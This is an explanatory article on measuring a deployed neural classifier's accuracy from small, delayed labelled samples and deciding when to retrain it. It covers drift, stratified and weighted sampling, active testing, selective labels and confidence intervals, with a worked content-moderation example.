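# Monitoring a deployed neural network's accuracy from labelled samples, and deciding when to retrain it

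## What it means to watch a model's accuracy in use

A neural network that sorts posts, scans or payments into categories learns from examples collected up to some date, and people then use it on data that arrives later. The world producing that data keeps changing while the trained network stays the same, so the network's share of correct answers can fall. Monitoring accuracy means measuring that share while the model is in use and deciding what to do when it drops. Most software faults leave a trace, such as a crash or an error message, but a fall in accuracy often doesn't. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse.

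Write f for the model, X for an input and Y for the correct answer. At time t, live traffic follows some joint distribution P_t(X, Y), which fixes how often each pairing of input and correct answer turns up. Accuracy at time t is then

a_t = P_t( f(X) = Y ),

the probability that the model is right on a prediction picked at random from current traffic. The error rate is 1 − a_t. In practice "correct" means "agrees with the label", where a label is the answer that the team takes as correct for one input, from a human reviewer or from a later outcome.

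The score that developers report before release estimates a_0. They get it by running the model on data held back from training and counting the correct answers. The result carries over to live use only if live inputs come from the same distribution as the held-back data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, expect every deployed model to meet inputs that break this condition. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of a_0 but no information about accuracy six months later.

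### The monitoring loop

In an invented example, a platform uses a classifier to decide whether posts break its rules. The classifier makes 100,000 decisions a day, was 94% accurate at release and must stay above 90%. A fall from 94% to 90% would raise the number of wrong decisions from 6,000 to 10,000 a day. Each week human reviewers label 400 randomly drawn predictions, and each label arrives seven days after the prediction. The 400 labels cover about one in 1,750 of the week's predictions, and the team should expect roughly 24 errors among them at 94% accuracy and 40 at 90%. The team has to use this small, delayed sample to distinguish between the two accuracy levels.

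The work runs in a loop:

1. The team draws a sample of predictions from live traffic. Here the draw is random; other designs exist, because labels cost money.
2. Reviewers label the sample. The label delay, the time from a prediction to the arrival of its label, is seven days.
3. The team estimates accuracy. If 370 of 400 predictions are right, the estimate is 92.5%, and the true figure could easily lie two points to either side.
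4. It compares the estimate with the alert threshold, the accuracy below which the monitoring rule calls for action.
5. After an alert, someone looks for the cause. It may be a real fall across all traffic, trouble in one slice (a single language, say), a broken data feed, or careless labelling.
6. The team decides whether to retrain. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that most research treats this as a yes-or-no choice, while practitioners also keep the current model running under closer watch, or go back to an earlier version.
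7. If the team retrains, it tests the new model and releases it.
8. It measures the new model's accuracy and makes that the baseline for later comparisons.

Someone has to choose the measure, the baseline and the threshold before any sample is useful. Naveed and colleagues call this stage "define" and list five that follow it (observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond). In the 94 sources they reviewed, tools largely automate observing, detecting and notifying, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating findings and responding to them.

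Two delays separate a drop in accuracy from its correction. The first is the wait for labels. If accuracy drops overnight to 88%, the classifier makes 12,000 wrong decisions a day. By the time the first label from that day arrives, it has made 84,000, which is 42,000 more than it would have at 94%. The second delay is the retraining latency, the time from the decision to retrain until the new model serves users. *When to Retrain* (2026) stresses this interval, during which the stale model keeps making predictions on changed data.

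### What changes in the data

Drift, in its broad sense, is any change over time in P_t(X, Y), with three standard forms. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X). Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the mix of correct answers, P(Y). Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(Y | X). Sadeghian and colleagues use "drift" to mean only concept drift. The radiology review *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives a hospital example of each form: the average age of patients rises, an epidemic makes one disease more common, or a new diagnostic protocol changes which visible signs count as disease.

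On the moderation platform, new slang changes the inputs, and a harassment campaign raises the share of posts that break the rules. If the platform rewrites its rule on insults, the same post can be acceptable in March and a violation in April. The classifier's output for that post doesn't change, so it becomes wrong under the new rule.

Real changes usually take more than one form. In medicine, as Podkopaev and Ramdas note, flu season changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, and a team usually can't verify that only one of these has changed. Accuracy can also fall when the relation the model should learn stays the same. If a software update strips the emoji from posts before they reach the classifier, for example, the inputs change and accuracy may fall, but that relation does not change. Sadeghian and colleagues class this as data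 corruption and warn that a detector based only on the error rate can flag it as concept drift, in which case retraining would fit the model to the corrupted data.

The timing of drift matters as much as its form. Drift can be abrupt (a new rule takes effect at midnight), gradual or incremental (slang spreads over months), or recurring (school holidays, elections). An abrupt fall in accuracy shows in full in the first complete week of labels. A decline of 0.2 points a week adds less than one expected error to each successive sample of 400, but after twenty weeks it has lowered accuracy from 94% to 90%.

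Recurring drift is easy to overlook. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found yearly cycles in the errors of models predicting hospital waits and flight delays, although the data showed no seasonal pattern. They also trained one neural network design twice on the same weather data, first using a full year and then only three months. The network trained on three months had a more strongly periodic error with higher peaks, which is a reason to be careful about retraining on recent data alone.

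### Harmful and harmless shifts

Much drift does not lower accuracy. Suppose a new community joins the platform and soon writes a quarter of all posts. If the classifier is right on 94% of the newcomers' posts, as it is on everyone else's, accuracy stays at 94%. If their slang is unlike anything in the training data and the classifier is right on only 74% of their posts, overall accuracy falls to 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 74% = 89%, which is below the floor. The inputs change by the same amount in both cases, so a monitor that compares this month's posts with last month's would raise the same alarm, and only labels can distinguish the two cases.

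Podkopaev and Ramdas give a similar example in which the mix of answers changes. Two classes form round clouds of points, centred two units to the left and right of a midline, each with a standard deviation of one. The right-hand class shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%, which is a large shift. But a boundary along the midline puts about 97.7% of each class on the correct side, so accuracy is the same under any mix.

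Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, whatever form the drift takes. They define a shift as harmful when the error rate on current data exceeds the error rate on the original data by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The moderation team accepts a fall of four points from the accuracy at release, which gives the same limit as its fixed floor of 90%. The two limits will differ if the team releases a better model. If a retrained classifier starts at 96%, the team would act at 92% under the four-point tolerance, but at 90% under the fixed floor. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method works with either kind of limit, but a team has to specify which one it means.

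Accuracy can also stay the same while the mix of errors changes in a way that matters. Suppose 10,000 of the day's 100,000 posts break the rules, and the classifier's 6,000 errors are 1,500 missed violations and 4,500 harmless posts wrongly flagged. Some months later, it misses 3,300 violations and wrongly flags 2,700 harmless posts. It still makes 6,000 errors, so accuracy is still 94%, but more than twice as many violations get through.

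*Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from successive years and found that, between 2017 and 2022, most of them got worse at recognising hateful posts and better at recognising non-hateful ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for monitoring toxicity filters, warns that a model may become more likely to miss harmful content even when the text as a whole drifts only modestly. A moderation team therefore has good reason to track missed harmful posts and wrongly flagged harmless posts separately, alongside overall accuracy.

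### How often models decline

In the broadest count of how often models degrade with age, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of 128 pairs of dataset and model type. They used 32 datasets from four fields (weather, hospital operations, airline delays and share prices) and paired each with four standard model types, one of them a neural network. They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained a model on the year of data before a randomly chosen date and compared its error some time later with its error at the start. They kept only models that predicted well when new, and only datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict.

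That figure covers slow rises in error as well as sudden collapses. The models also predicted quantities, so the measure was squared error, which does not convert into points of accuracy. All the deployments were replays of historical data.

A fixed model's expected error stays the same unless the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes, so a lasting rise in error requires some change in that distribution, even one that no plot reveals. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that this ageing is separate from drift in the data therefore cannot be literally true. Their experiment does show that visible drift is a poor guide to decline. On one dataset, a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network given the same training and test data began to fail after a good first year. Some other models held steady through obvious drift.

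In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) focused on neural networks and measured accuracy itself for one task, classifying the sitter's sex in 37,921 American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. For each year, they trained 21 models on everything up to that year and tested them on the other years. Averaged over all later years, accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest convolutional network, a standard design for images, fell from about 93% to 79%. These averages span decades, so they are not yearly rates.

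The results depended heavily on the last year of training data. All 21 models trained on portraits up to 1944 did 8 to 25 points worse on later years. Of the models trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. A baseline measured in an unusually hard period makes later accuracy look better by comparison, which can hide a later decline.

On a second task, sorting scientific abstracts into seven subjects, the losses were much smaller. The measure for this task was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. Most models started near 98% and lost about three points. Across the study, the model that scored best at training time was often among the least robust afterwards, so a high score at release does not justify checking less often.

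Results from hospital studies vary just as widely. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that one recurrent neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting deaths in hospital maintained their performance for more than a year and then declined gradually.

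*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong study, found hardly any decline. It trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The oldest data gave an AUC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878, and the best result, 0.881, came from the 2013 data.

For moderation, the evidence leans towards a decline in accuracy over time. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a lexicon of hateful terms across more than a century, reports that earlier work consistently found sharp drops when hate-speech classifiers were applied to posts written long before or after their training data. Together, these studies make some decline likely for the example classifier, but they give no usable estimate of when it will happen or how large it will be, so the team has to measure that on its own traffic.

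### What practitioners report

In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a survey called *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. It mainly covers generative AI, but much of it applies equally to classifiers.

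Practitioners raised problems with nearly every step of checking whether a system still works as intended. Some asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and called for agreement on how far performance could deviate from it before triggering a review. They complained that they lacked high-quality correct answers to measure against, and one paper in the review describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". How often to check remained an open question ("Does continuous really mean continuous?"). One participant said that people in the field ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether. Two reviewers sorted the practitioners' comments by theme, working from notes of unrecorded sessions. The comments are good evidence of what troubles practitioners, but they show little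 about how many teams have solved these problems.

Published monitoring methods offer limited guidance because few have been tested in use. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Only two sources monitor concept drift, the least monitored property, which can make a once-correct answer wrong and is hard to observe without labels. According to *When to Retrain*, most teams decide when to retrain by rule of thumb. They do it every night, when a dashboard alarm fires, or when someone notices a problem.

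## Which predictions to label, and when

The moderation team can label 400 of the classifier's 700,000 predictions each week. It has to draw them from a log of live traffic that records each post as the classifier received it, the classifier's decision and score, the time, and the post's chance of going to a reviewer. If every post has a known chance above zero, the team can use the sample to estimate the classifier's accuracy on all traffic. A post with no chance of going to a reviewer can't affect the estimate, however large the sample.

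The team also has to decide what to count. Accuracy gives each decision the same weight. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that counts views instead. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a policy, so one widely viewed mistake can outweigh thousands that nobody saw.

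### Complaints, appeals and doubtful cases

Appeals require no extra labelling, but they are a poor substitute for a random sample. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 13,000 posts a day, 4,500 of them wrongly. Suppose that 40% of authors appeal against a wrong flag and 5% against a right one. The platform receives 2,225 appeals a day, and the classifier was right in only 19% of them, compared with 65% of all flags. None of the appeals concerns a missed violation, because authors don't appeal when their posts stay up. The number of appeals can also double just because a new version of the app makes the appeal button easier to find.

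Dobi and colleagues note other gaps in user reports: many harms go unreported, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

Reviewing only the posts on which the classifier is least certain also gives a biased estimate. Suppose accuracy is 70% on the least certain tenth of posts and 96.7% on the rest, or 94% overall. The reviewed posts give an estimate of 70%, and changes in that estimate can fail to match changes in overall accuracy. If the classifier makes confident errors on new slang, accuracy on the other nine tenths might fall to 90% and overall accuracy to 88%, while accuracy on the reviewed tenth stays at 70%.

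### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every prediction has the same chance of selection. Let c_i be 1 if the i-th sampled prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is

â = (c_1 + … + c_n) / n,

and its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 400 labels and a true accuracy of 94%, that is 1.19 percentage points. The method needs no prior knowledge of where the errors are, but it spends most of its labels on easy posts.

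Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h holds a share W_h of the traffic and has accuracy a_h, and n_h of its predictions get labels, then

â = Σ W_h â_h, with standard error √( Σ W_h² a_h(1 − a_h) / n_h ).

Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, splits a fixed number of labels n so that this error is as small as possible:

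n_h = n × W_h σ_h / Σ_k W_k σ_k, where σ_h = √(a_h(1 − a_h)).

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its accuracy is close to 50%, where the result of each check is hardest to guess.

The moderation team can build strata from the classifier's own scores:

| Stratum | Posts a day | Errors a day | Accuracy | σ_h | Labels (Neyman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left up, low score | 80,000 | 400 | 99.5% | 0.071 | 157 |
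| Left up, borderline score | 7,000 | 1,100 | 84.3% | 0.364 | 71 |
| Flagged | 13,000 | 4,500 | 65.4% | 0.476 | 172 |

Suppose that in one week reviewers find 156 of the 157 low-score decisions right, 60 of the 71 borderline ones and 112 of the 172 flags. The estimated accuracy is 0.80 × 156/157 + 0.07 × 60/71 + 0.13 × 112/172 = 93.9%. The raw share of right decisions in the sample is 328 out of 400, or 82%, and a dashboard that plotted it would wrongly show a large drop in accuracy.

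The standard error of this design is 0.72 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,090 labels to match it.

The team has to guess the stratum accuracies before it samples, usually from earlier weeks. A bad guess does not bias the estimate, as long as every stratum gets at least one label. Each prediction within a stratum has the same chance of selection, so each stratum's estimate is right on average, and so is the weighted sum of these estimates.

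A bad guess at the strata's error rates makes the accuracy estimate less precise, and drift can turn a good guess into a bad one. If new slang raises the error rate in the low-score stratum from 0.5% to 5%, overall accuracy falls to 90.4%. The old allocation then has a standard error of 1.50 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.47 of a simple random sample, so it has lost its advantage just as accuracy nears the 90% floor. This is a reason to give the low-score stratum more labels than Neyman's formula does.

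### Rare violations

Overall accuracy barely reflects how well a classifier detects rare violations. If 200 of the day's 100,000 posts contain violent threats, missing them all lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 posts contains 0.8 such posts on average, and 45% of weekly samples contain none.

The relevant measure is recall, the share of actual violations that the classifier flags. Across all types of violation, recall was 85% at release (8,500 of 10,000). It fell to 67% in the earlier example where the mix of errors changed.

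The week's stratified sample can also be used to estimate recall. Scaled up to a day's traffic, it gives 8,465 violations caught, 1,085 missed in the borderline stratum and 510 missed in the low-score stratum, so recall is about 84%. But the figure of 510 is based on a single post in the sample. The recall estimate would have been 89% with no such post and 80% with two.

To measure recall well, the team has to move labels from the flagged posts to the posts left up:

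| Design | Labels: low score / borderline / flagged | Standard error, accuracy | Standard error, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 320 / 28 / 52 | 1.19 points | 5.6 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to traffic | 320 / 28 / 52 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Neyman, for accuracy | 157 / 71 / 172 | 0.72 | 4.7 |
| Neyman, for recall | 243 / 110 / 47 | 1.00 | 3.9 |

The last design is a reasonable compromise for a platform that is concerned about missed violations, and it still measures accuracy better than a simple random sample does. But three broad strata are not enough for a category as rare as violent threats.

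### Unequal chances and weights

A more flexible design gives each prediction i its own chance of selection, π_i, and weights its result by 1/π_i:

â = Σ (c_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i).

A post with a 1 in 500 chance of being chosen for labelling represents 500 posts. The stratified estimate is the special case in which all posts in a stratum have the same chance.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select content in proportion to

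w = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The risk score comes from the platform's own safety models and affects only which items get labels. The small constant ε gives content with a very low score some chance of being sampled. In production, both exponents are 1. Samples chosen by views and risk score together contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size chosen by views alone. An automatic judge labels most of the sample, so some labels are wrong.

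Making selection depend too strongly on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by the same team, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly a further 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. It widens because some items with a tiny chance of selection still enter the sample, and these carry very large weights.

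A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², where w_i is now the final weight of a sampled item. If 390 of 400 labels have weight 1 and the other ten have weight 100, the effective sample size is about 19. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

The risk score can also go stale. In the simulation, degrading the score widened the intervals by 27% and then 63%, but the estimates stayed nearly unbiased, with errors below 0.3% of the true value. A team with a stale score therefore needs more labels for the same precision, but its estimates remain reliable as long as it logs each prediction's actual chance of being selected for labelling.

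### What active testing saves

Active testing uses a second model to predict where labels will be most informative, and concentrates the sample there. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried a stratified version on four question-answering benchmarks. A smaller model answered each question ten times. The method grouped questions by how much those answers varied, and used the smaller model's agreement with itself in place of the unknown σ_h. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform random sampling for the same precision, with an average of 22.9%. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen uniformly at random. The average saving would free about 92 of the moderation team's 400 weekly labels.

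The older standard method, LURE, picks items one at a time and weights each by its chance of being selected. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to these tasks, it did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. If the smaller model is sure about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question rarely enters the sample and gets a very large weight when it does.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, also found LURE worse than random sampling on two image-classification datasets. Their own method uses a predictor to guess every label in the pool. The average loss implied by those guesses is known exactly, so the real labels are needed only to correct it. The method also gives every item the same small minimum chance of being chosen for labelling. In 1,000 trials with budgets of up to 500 labels, it estimated average loss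 better than random sampling on six datasets, except for one setting that tied on one dataset.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran a published method that gives equal weight to uniform random sampling and to sampling where the model is uncertain, and they tried increasing the weight on uniform sampling. Uniform sampling alone produced confidence intervals about as narrow as those from the equal mixture, and sometimes slightly narrower.

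Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, compared a Bayesian form of active testing with random sampling on ten datasets. Active testing had the lower overall error in most settings but often remained biased. On a set of newsgroup posts where true accuracy was 69.5%, its average estimate was too high at 60 to 100 labels. The usual error measure did not show this because the spread of the estimates was shrinking at the same time. The bias comes from that estimator, and properly weighted ones avoid it. Still, a steady two-point overestimate would use up half of the moderation team's four-point tolerance every week.

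All these experiments used fixed pools of data, with no drift during the test. For a weekly check on live traffic, fixed strata with a generous minimum sample from each seem safer, even if they save fewer labels.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A reviewer can label any post that the platform has stored. In other uses the label is a later outcome, and the decision determines whether anyone observes it. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem, known as selective labels, in bail decisions. In medicine it has an older name, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983 on patients who never get the definitive test.

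Suppose a model approves 7,000 of 10,000 loan applicants and 5% of them default. Its accuracy on the approved applicants is 95%. If 60% of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid, the model was right about only 1,200 of them, and its overall accuracy is 78.5%. The bank can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so from its own data it can conclude only that overall accuracy is between 66.5% (every refusal was wrong) and 96.5% (every refusal was right).

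The most dependable remedy is to decide a small share of cases at random. If the bank approves a random 2% of the applicants whom the model would refuse, it makes 60 extra loans, each representing 50 refusals. The standard error of overall accuracy is then about 1.9 percentage points, but the bank should expect 24 of the 60 loans to default.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested this approach on models that predict laboratory results to prevent needless tests. It added randomness to the alerts doctors receive and weighted the observed results accordingly. In simulations, this recovered the models' actual performance without requiring the records to capture every reason for ordering a test.

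Where randomising is unacceptable, the alternatives all lean on assumptions:

- Lenders have long used "reject inference", which fills in or reweights the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the main variants. They work only as well as the guess about the people refused.
- *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers, since a lenient one produces outcomes for people whom a strict one would have refused. This needs cases to reach decision-makers more or less at random.
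- De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use the cases on which experts reliably agree to fill some of the gaps. They argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here even when the data record everything relevant. A strict cut-off shows why: everyone below it has a zero chance of a loan, and no weight can make up for that.

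Retraining on the visible outcomes makes the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that the retrained model can be as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one group, a tenth of the population. Retraining on that group pushes the model's single parameter to its upper limit, while training on everyone would push it to zero. They propose training against the worst case consistent with known bounds on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. In a lending experiment, the results came close to those of training with every label, but the method needs trustworthy bounds.

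*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) includes content moderation among the affected fields. If the platform relied on user reports for its labels, it could never get labels for the posts it removed. The moderation team avoids this problem by storing removed posts so that reviewers can read them.

### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but the prediction has changed it. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 patients as high-risk, and 300 of them would deteriorate without extra care. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of these cases, only 150 patients deteriorate. The share of alerts that look right falls from 30% to 15%, although the model is as good as before. A model retrained on these records would underestimate how likely such patients are to deteriorate without extra care.

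Valdrighi and colleagues represent this by letting the data distribution D(θ) depend on the model θ in use. Earlier theory shows that repeated retraining on fresh data converges if the population reacts mildly enough to each change of model. The resulting model is the best one for the data that arise when it is in use, but not necessarily the best overall. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee no longer holds when labels are also selective.

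The hospital has to decide whether to compare predictions with the outcomes that occur while the model is in use or with those that would have occurred without it. Ordinary records provide the first kind of outcome. To observe the second, the hospital has to withhold predictions from a random share of patients. With a 5% share, 50 high-risk patients would get no alert, about 15 of them would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved seven or eight of those. Many hospitals could not justify that, and might randomise only among borderline cases where the benefit of treatment is in doubt.

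Labels are easier to get in content moderation, because reviewers can judge stored posts without showing them to users. Leaving up a random 1% of flagged posts would expose users to about 85 violations a day. Reviewers should not see the classifier's decision first, because they may just agree with it.

### When to buy labels

The designs so far assume a steady supply of labels. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, ask whether a team should buy more at some times than at others. They look for the policy with the smallest loss

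L = cQ + R,

where Q is the average number of labels per prediction, c is the cost of a label and R is the monitoring error. In the simplest version, R is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. If the team only needs to know whether accuracy is above the alert threshold, R counts the times when the estimate is on the wrong side, either equally or in proportion to how far true accuracy is from the threshold.

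They compare three policies. Periodic querying buys a batch of labels at fixed intervals and keeps the resulting estimate until the next batch. Request-and-reverify, an earlier method, buys a batch only when a detector finds an anomaly in the inputs or in the model's confidence scores. MLDemon combines regular and triggered labelling:

1. The detector scores how unusual recent traffic looks. For most of the tests it compared the model's last 75 confidence scores with the 75 before them.
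2. MLDemon ranks this score against all earlier ones.
3. It converts the rank into a labelling interval k, the number of predictions between two labels. Unusual traffic gets a shorter interval.
4. It keeps k between a minimum that protects the budget and a maximum that applies however calm the traffic looks.
5. Once k predictions have passed since the last label, it buys another, and it estimates accuracy as the mean of the n most recent labels.

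The maximum interval is

k_max = (ℓ − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (nΔ/2).

Here ε is the monitoring error the team permits, and Δ is the most that accuracy can change from one prediction to the next. The margin ℓ equals ε, unless the team only needs to know which side of the threshold accuracy is on. In that case, ℓ is the larger of ε and the distance from the estimate to the threshold. The square root allows for sampling noise. The n labels are on average about nk/2 predictions old, so accuracy may have changed by up to nkΔ/2 since then, and the rest of the margin must cover that change.

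Suppose the moderation team permits an error of five points and averages its last 1,500 labels. If accuracy can change by at most 0.2 points a week, then by the formula the team needs to label only one in about every 7,000 predictions, or 100 a week. If accuracy can change by one point a week, the team needs about 500 labels a week, which is more than it has.

Ginart and colleagues tested the policies on eight data streams of 1,000 to 20,000 predictions each: spam email, typing rhythms, Australian rainfall, facial emotions, masked faces, web images and two synthetic sets. They scored each policy on its trade-off between labels and monitoring error across a range of label budgets, with lower scores being better. Using three error measures per stream, MLDemon had the best score in 19 of 24 comparisons. In the other five it was at most 18% worse than the best policy, while request-and-reverify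 was on average 62% worse than the best policy.

In a further test, random noise replaced the detector, and MLDemon's score for average error improved on four of six streams. The anomaly signal therefore can't explain most of MLDemon's lead. A more likely explanation is that MLDemon spreads its labels out and keeps a rolling average, whereas the periodic policy in these tests collected 15 labels in a row and then waited. A team that draws posts at random throughout the week already has much of that benefit.

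The case against labelling only after an anomaly is stronger, because Ginart and colleagues prove that this policy has no useful worst-case guarantee with any detector that looks at a fixed window of inputs. They construct a stream whose inputs settle on one constant value, which makes the detector's score constant too, while the correct answer for that value keeps changing. If the score is below the trigger, the policy never requests another label and its estimate stays fixed. If the score is above the trigger, the policy requests a label for every prediction. In both cases the loss stays above a fixed amount, however slowly the data drift. The moderation platform would have a mild form of this problem when it rewrites its rule on insults, because the correct answers would change even if the inputs did not.

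The worst-case loss for both periodic querying and MLDemon falls roughly in proportion to Δ^(1/4) as drift slows, and no policy can do better. MLDemon therefore has no worst-case advantage over periodic querying. It does better on average if accuracy drifts at random and all that matters is whether accuracy is above or below the threshold, because it can wait longer between queries while accuracy is far from the threshold. In that case, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels, compared with eight times in the worst case.

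These guarantees assume that drift is bounded, that labels are correct and that they arrive immediately. The moderation team can't count on any of these. A rule change at midnight can move accuracy by several points from one prediction to the next, and reviewers make mistakes. A label requested in response to an anomaly arrives a week later, after another 700,000 predictions.

The team should use most of its labels for a steady weekly sample. It might hold back 50 to 80 for unusual traffic and for planned events such as a rule change, which it knows about without a detector. It also has to log the probability of selection for these extra labels, or they will skew the accuracy estimate towards the unusual traffic.

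## Estimating accuracy from the labelled sample

Suppose that one week the team draws a simple random sample of 400 predictions and reviewers find 376 of them right. The estimated accuracy is 94%, but another sample from the same week would have given a slightly different figure. If each sampled prediction is right with probability a, independently of the others, the number of right ones, K, follows a binomial distribution:

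P(K = k) = C(n, k) a^k (1 − a)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k predictions out of n. Drawing 400 predictions from 700,000 without replacement departs from this model by a negligible amount.

The earlier formula for the standard error, √(a(1 − a)/n), comes from the variance of a single result. Each result c_i is 1 or 0, so it equals its own square. Both therefore have mean a, and the variance of c_i is a − a² = a(1 − a). The variances of independent results add, so their sum K has variance na(1 − a). Dividing K by n divides its variance by n², which leaves a(1 − a)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that. The team doesn't know a, so it uses the estimate of 94%, which again gives 1.19 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the volume of traffic, so a platform with ten times the traffic would need no more labels for the same precision.

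### Three confidence intervals

The normal interval is â ± z√(â(1 − â)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution.

The Wilson interval keeps every value of a for which the observed â is within 1.96 standard errors, but computes the standard error from a itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(K + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(â(1 − â) + z²/4n).

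The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 376 or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 376 or fewer would have that probability.

| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 376 of 400 | 91.7% to 96.3% | 91.2% to 95.9% | 91.2% to 96.1% |
| 400 of 400 | 100% to 100% | 99.0% to 100% | 99.1% to 100% |
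| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |

For the full weekly sample, the choice between the normal and Wilson intervals moves the limits by at most half a percentage point. But when the normal interval misses the true accuracy, it tends to be too high. If true accuracy is 94%, the whole normal interval lies above it in about 5% of samples and below it in about 1%, compared with about 2% and 3% for the Wilson interval. A sample that has few errors by chance also has a small standard error, which makes the normal interval too narrow as well as too high.

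Near 100% accuracy, the normal interval can fail badly even with many labels. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that a 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5% in 94.5% of samples of 591 observations, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. When a sample has one error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.96/n. At n = 592 this limit drops just below 0.5%, so the interval from any sample with exactly one error no longer contains the true rate.

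Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of the problem in simulated tests of language models. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, and with 100 questions per test, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval.

Wilson is the best default for the moderation team, especially for a slice with only 20 labels a week. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but Brown and colleagues call its intervals "wastefully conservative". *Confidence intervals*, a page in NIST's engineering statistics handbook, still offers it for samples that are very small or contain very few failures. Clopper-Pearson makes sense if the team has promised someone that coverage will never be below 95%, or if accuracy is so close to 100% that a week's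 sample usually contains no errors. When accuracy is that high, Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84%, because a single error puts the whole interval below the true accuracy.

A team concerned only about low accuracy can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and use the lower Wilson limit alone. If 376 of 400 sampled predictions are correct, the team can say with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 91.7%.

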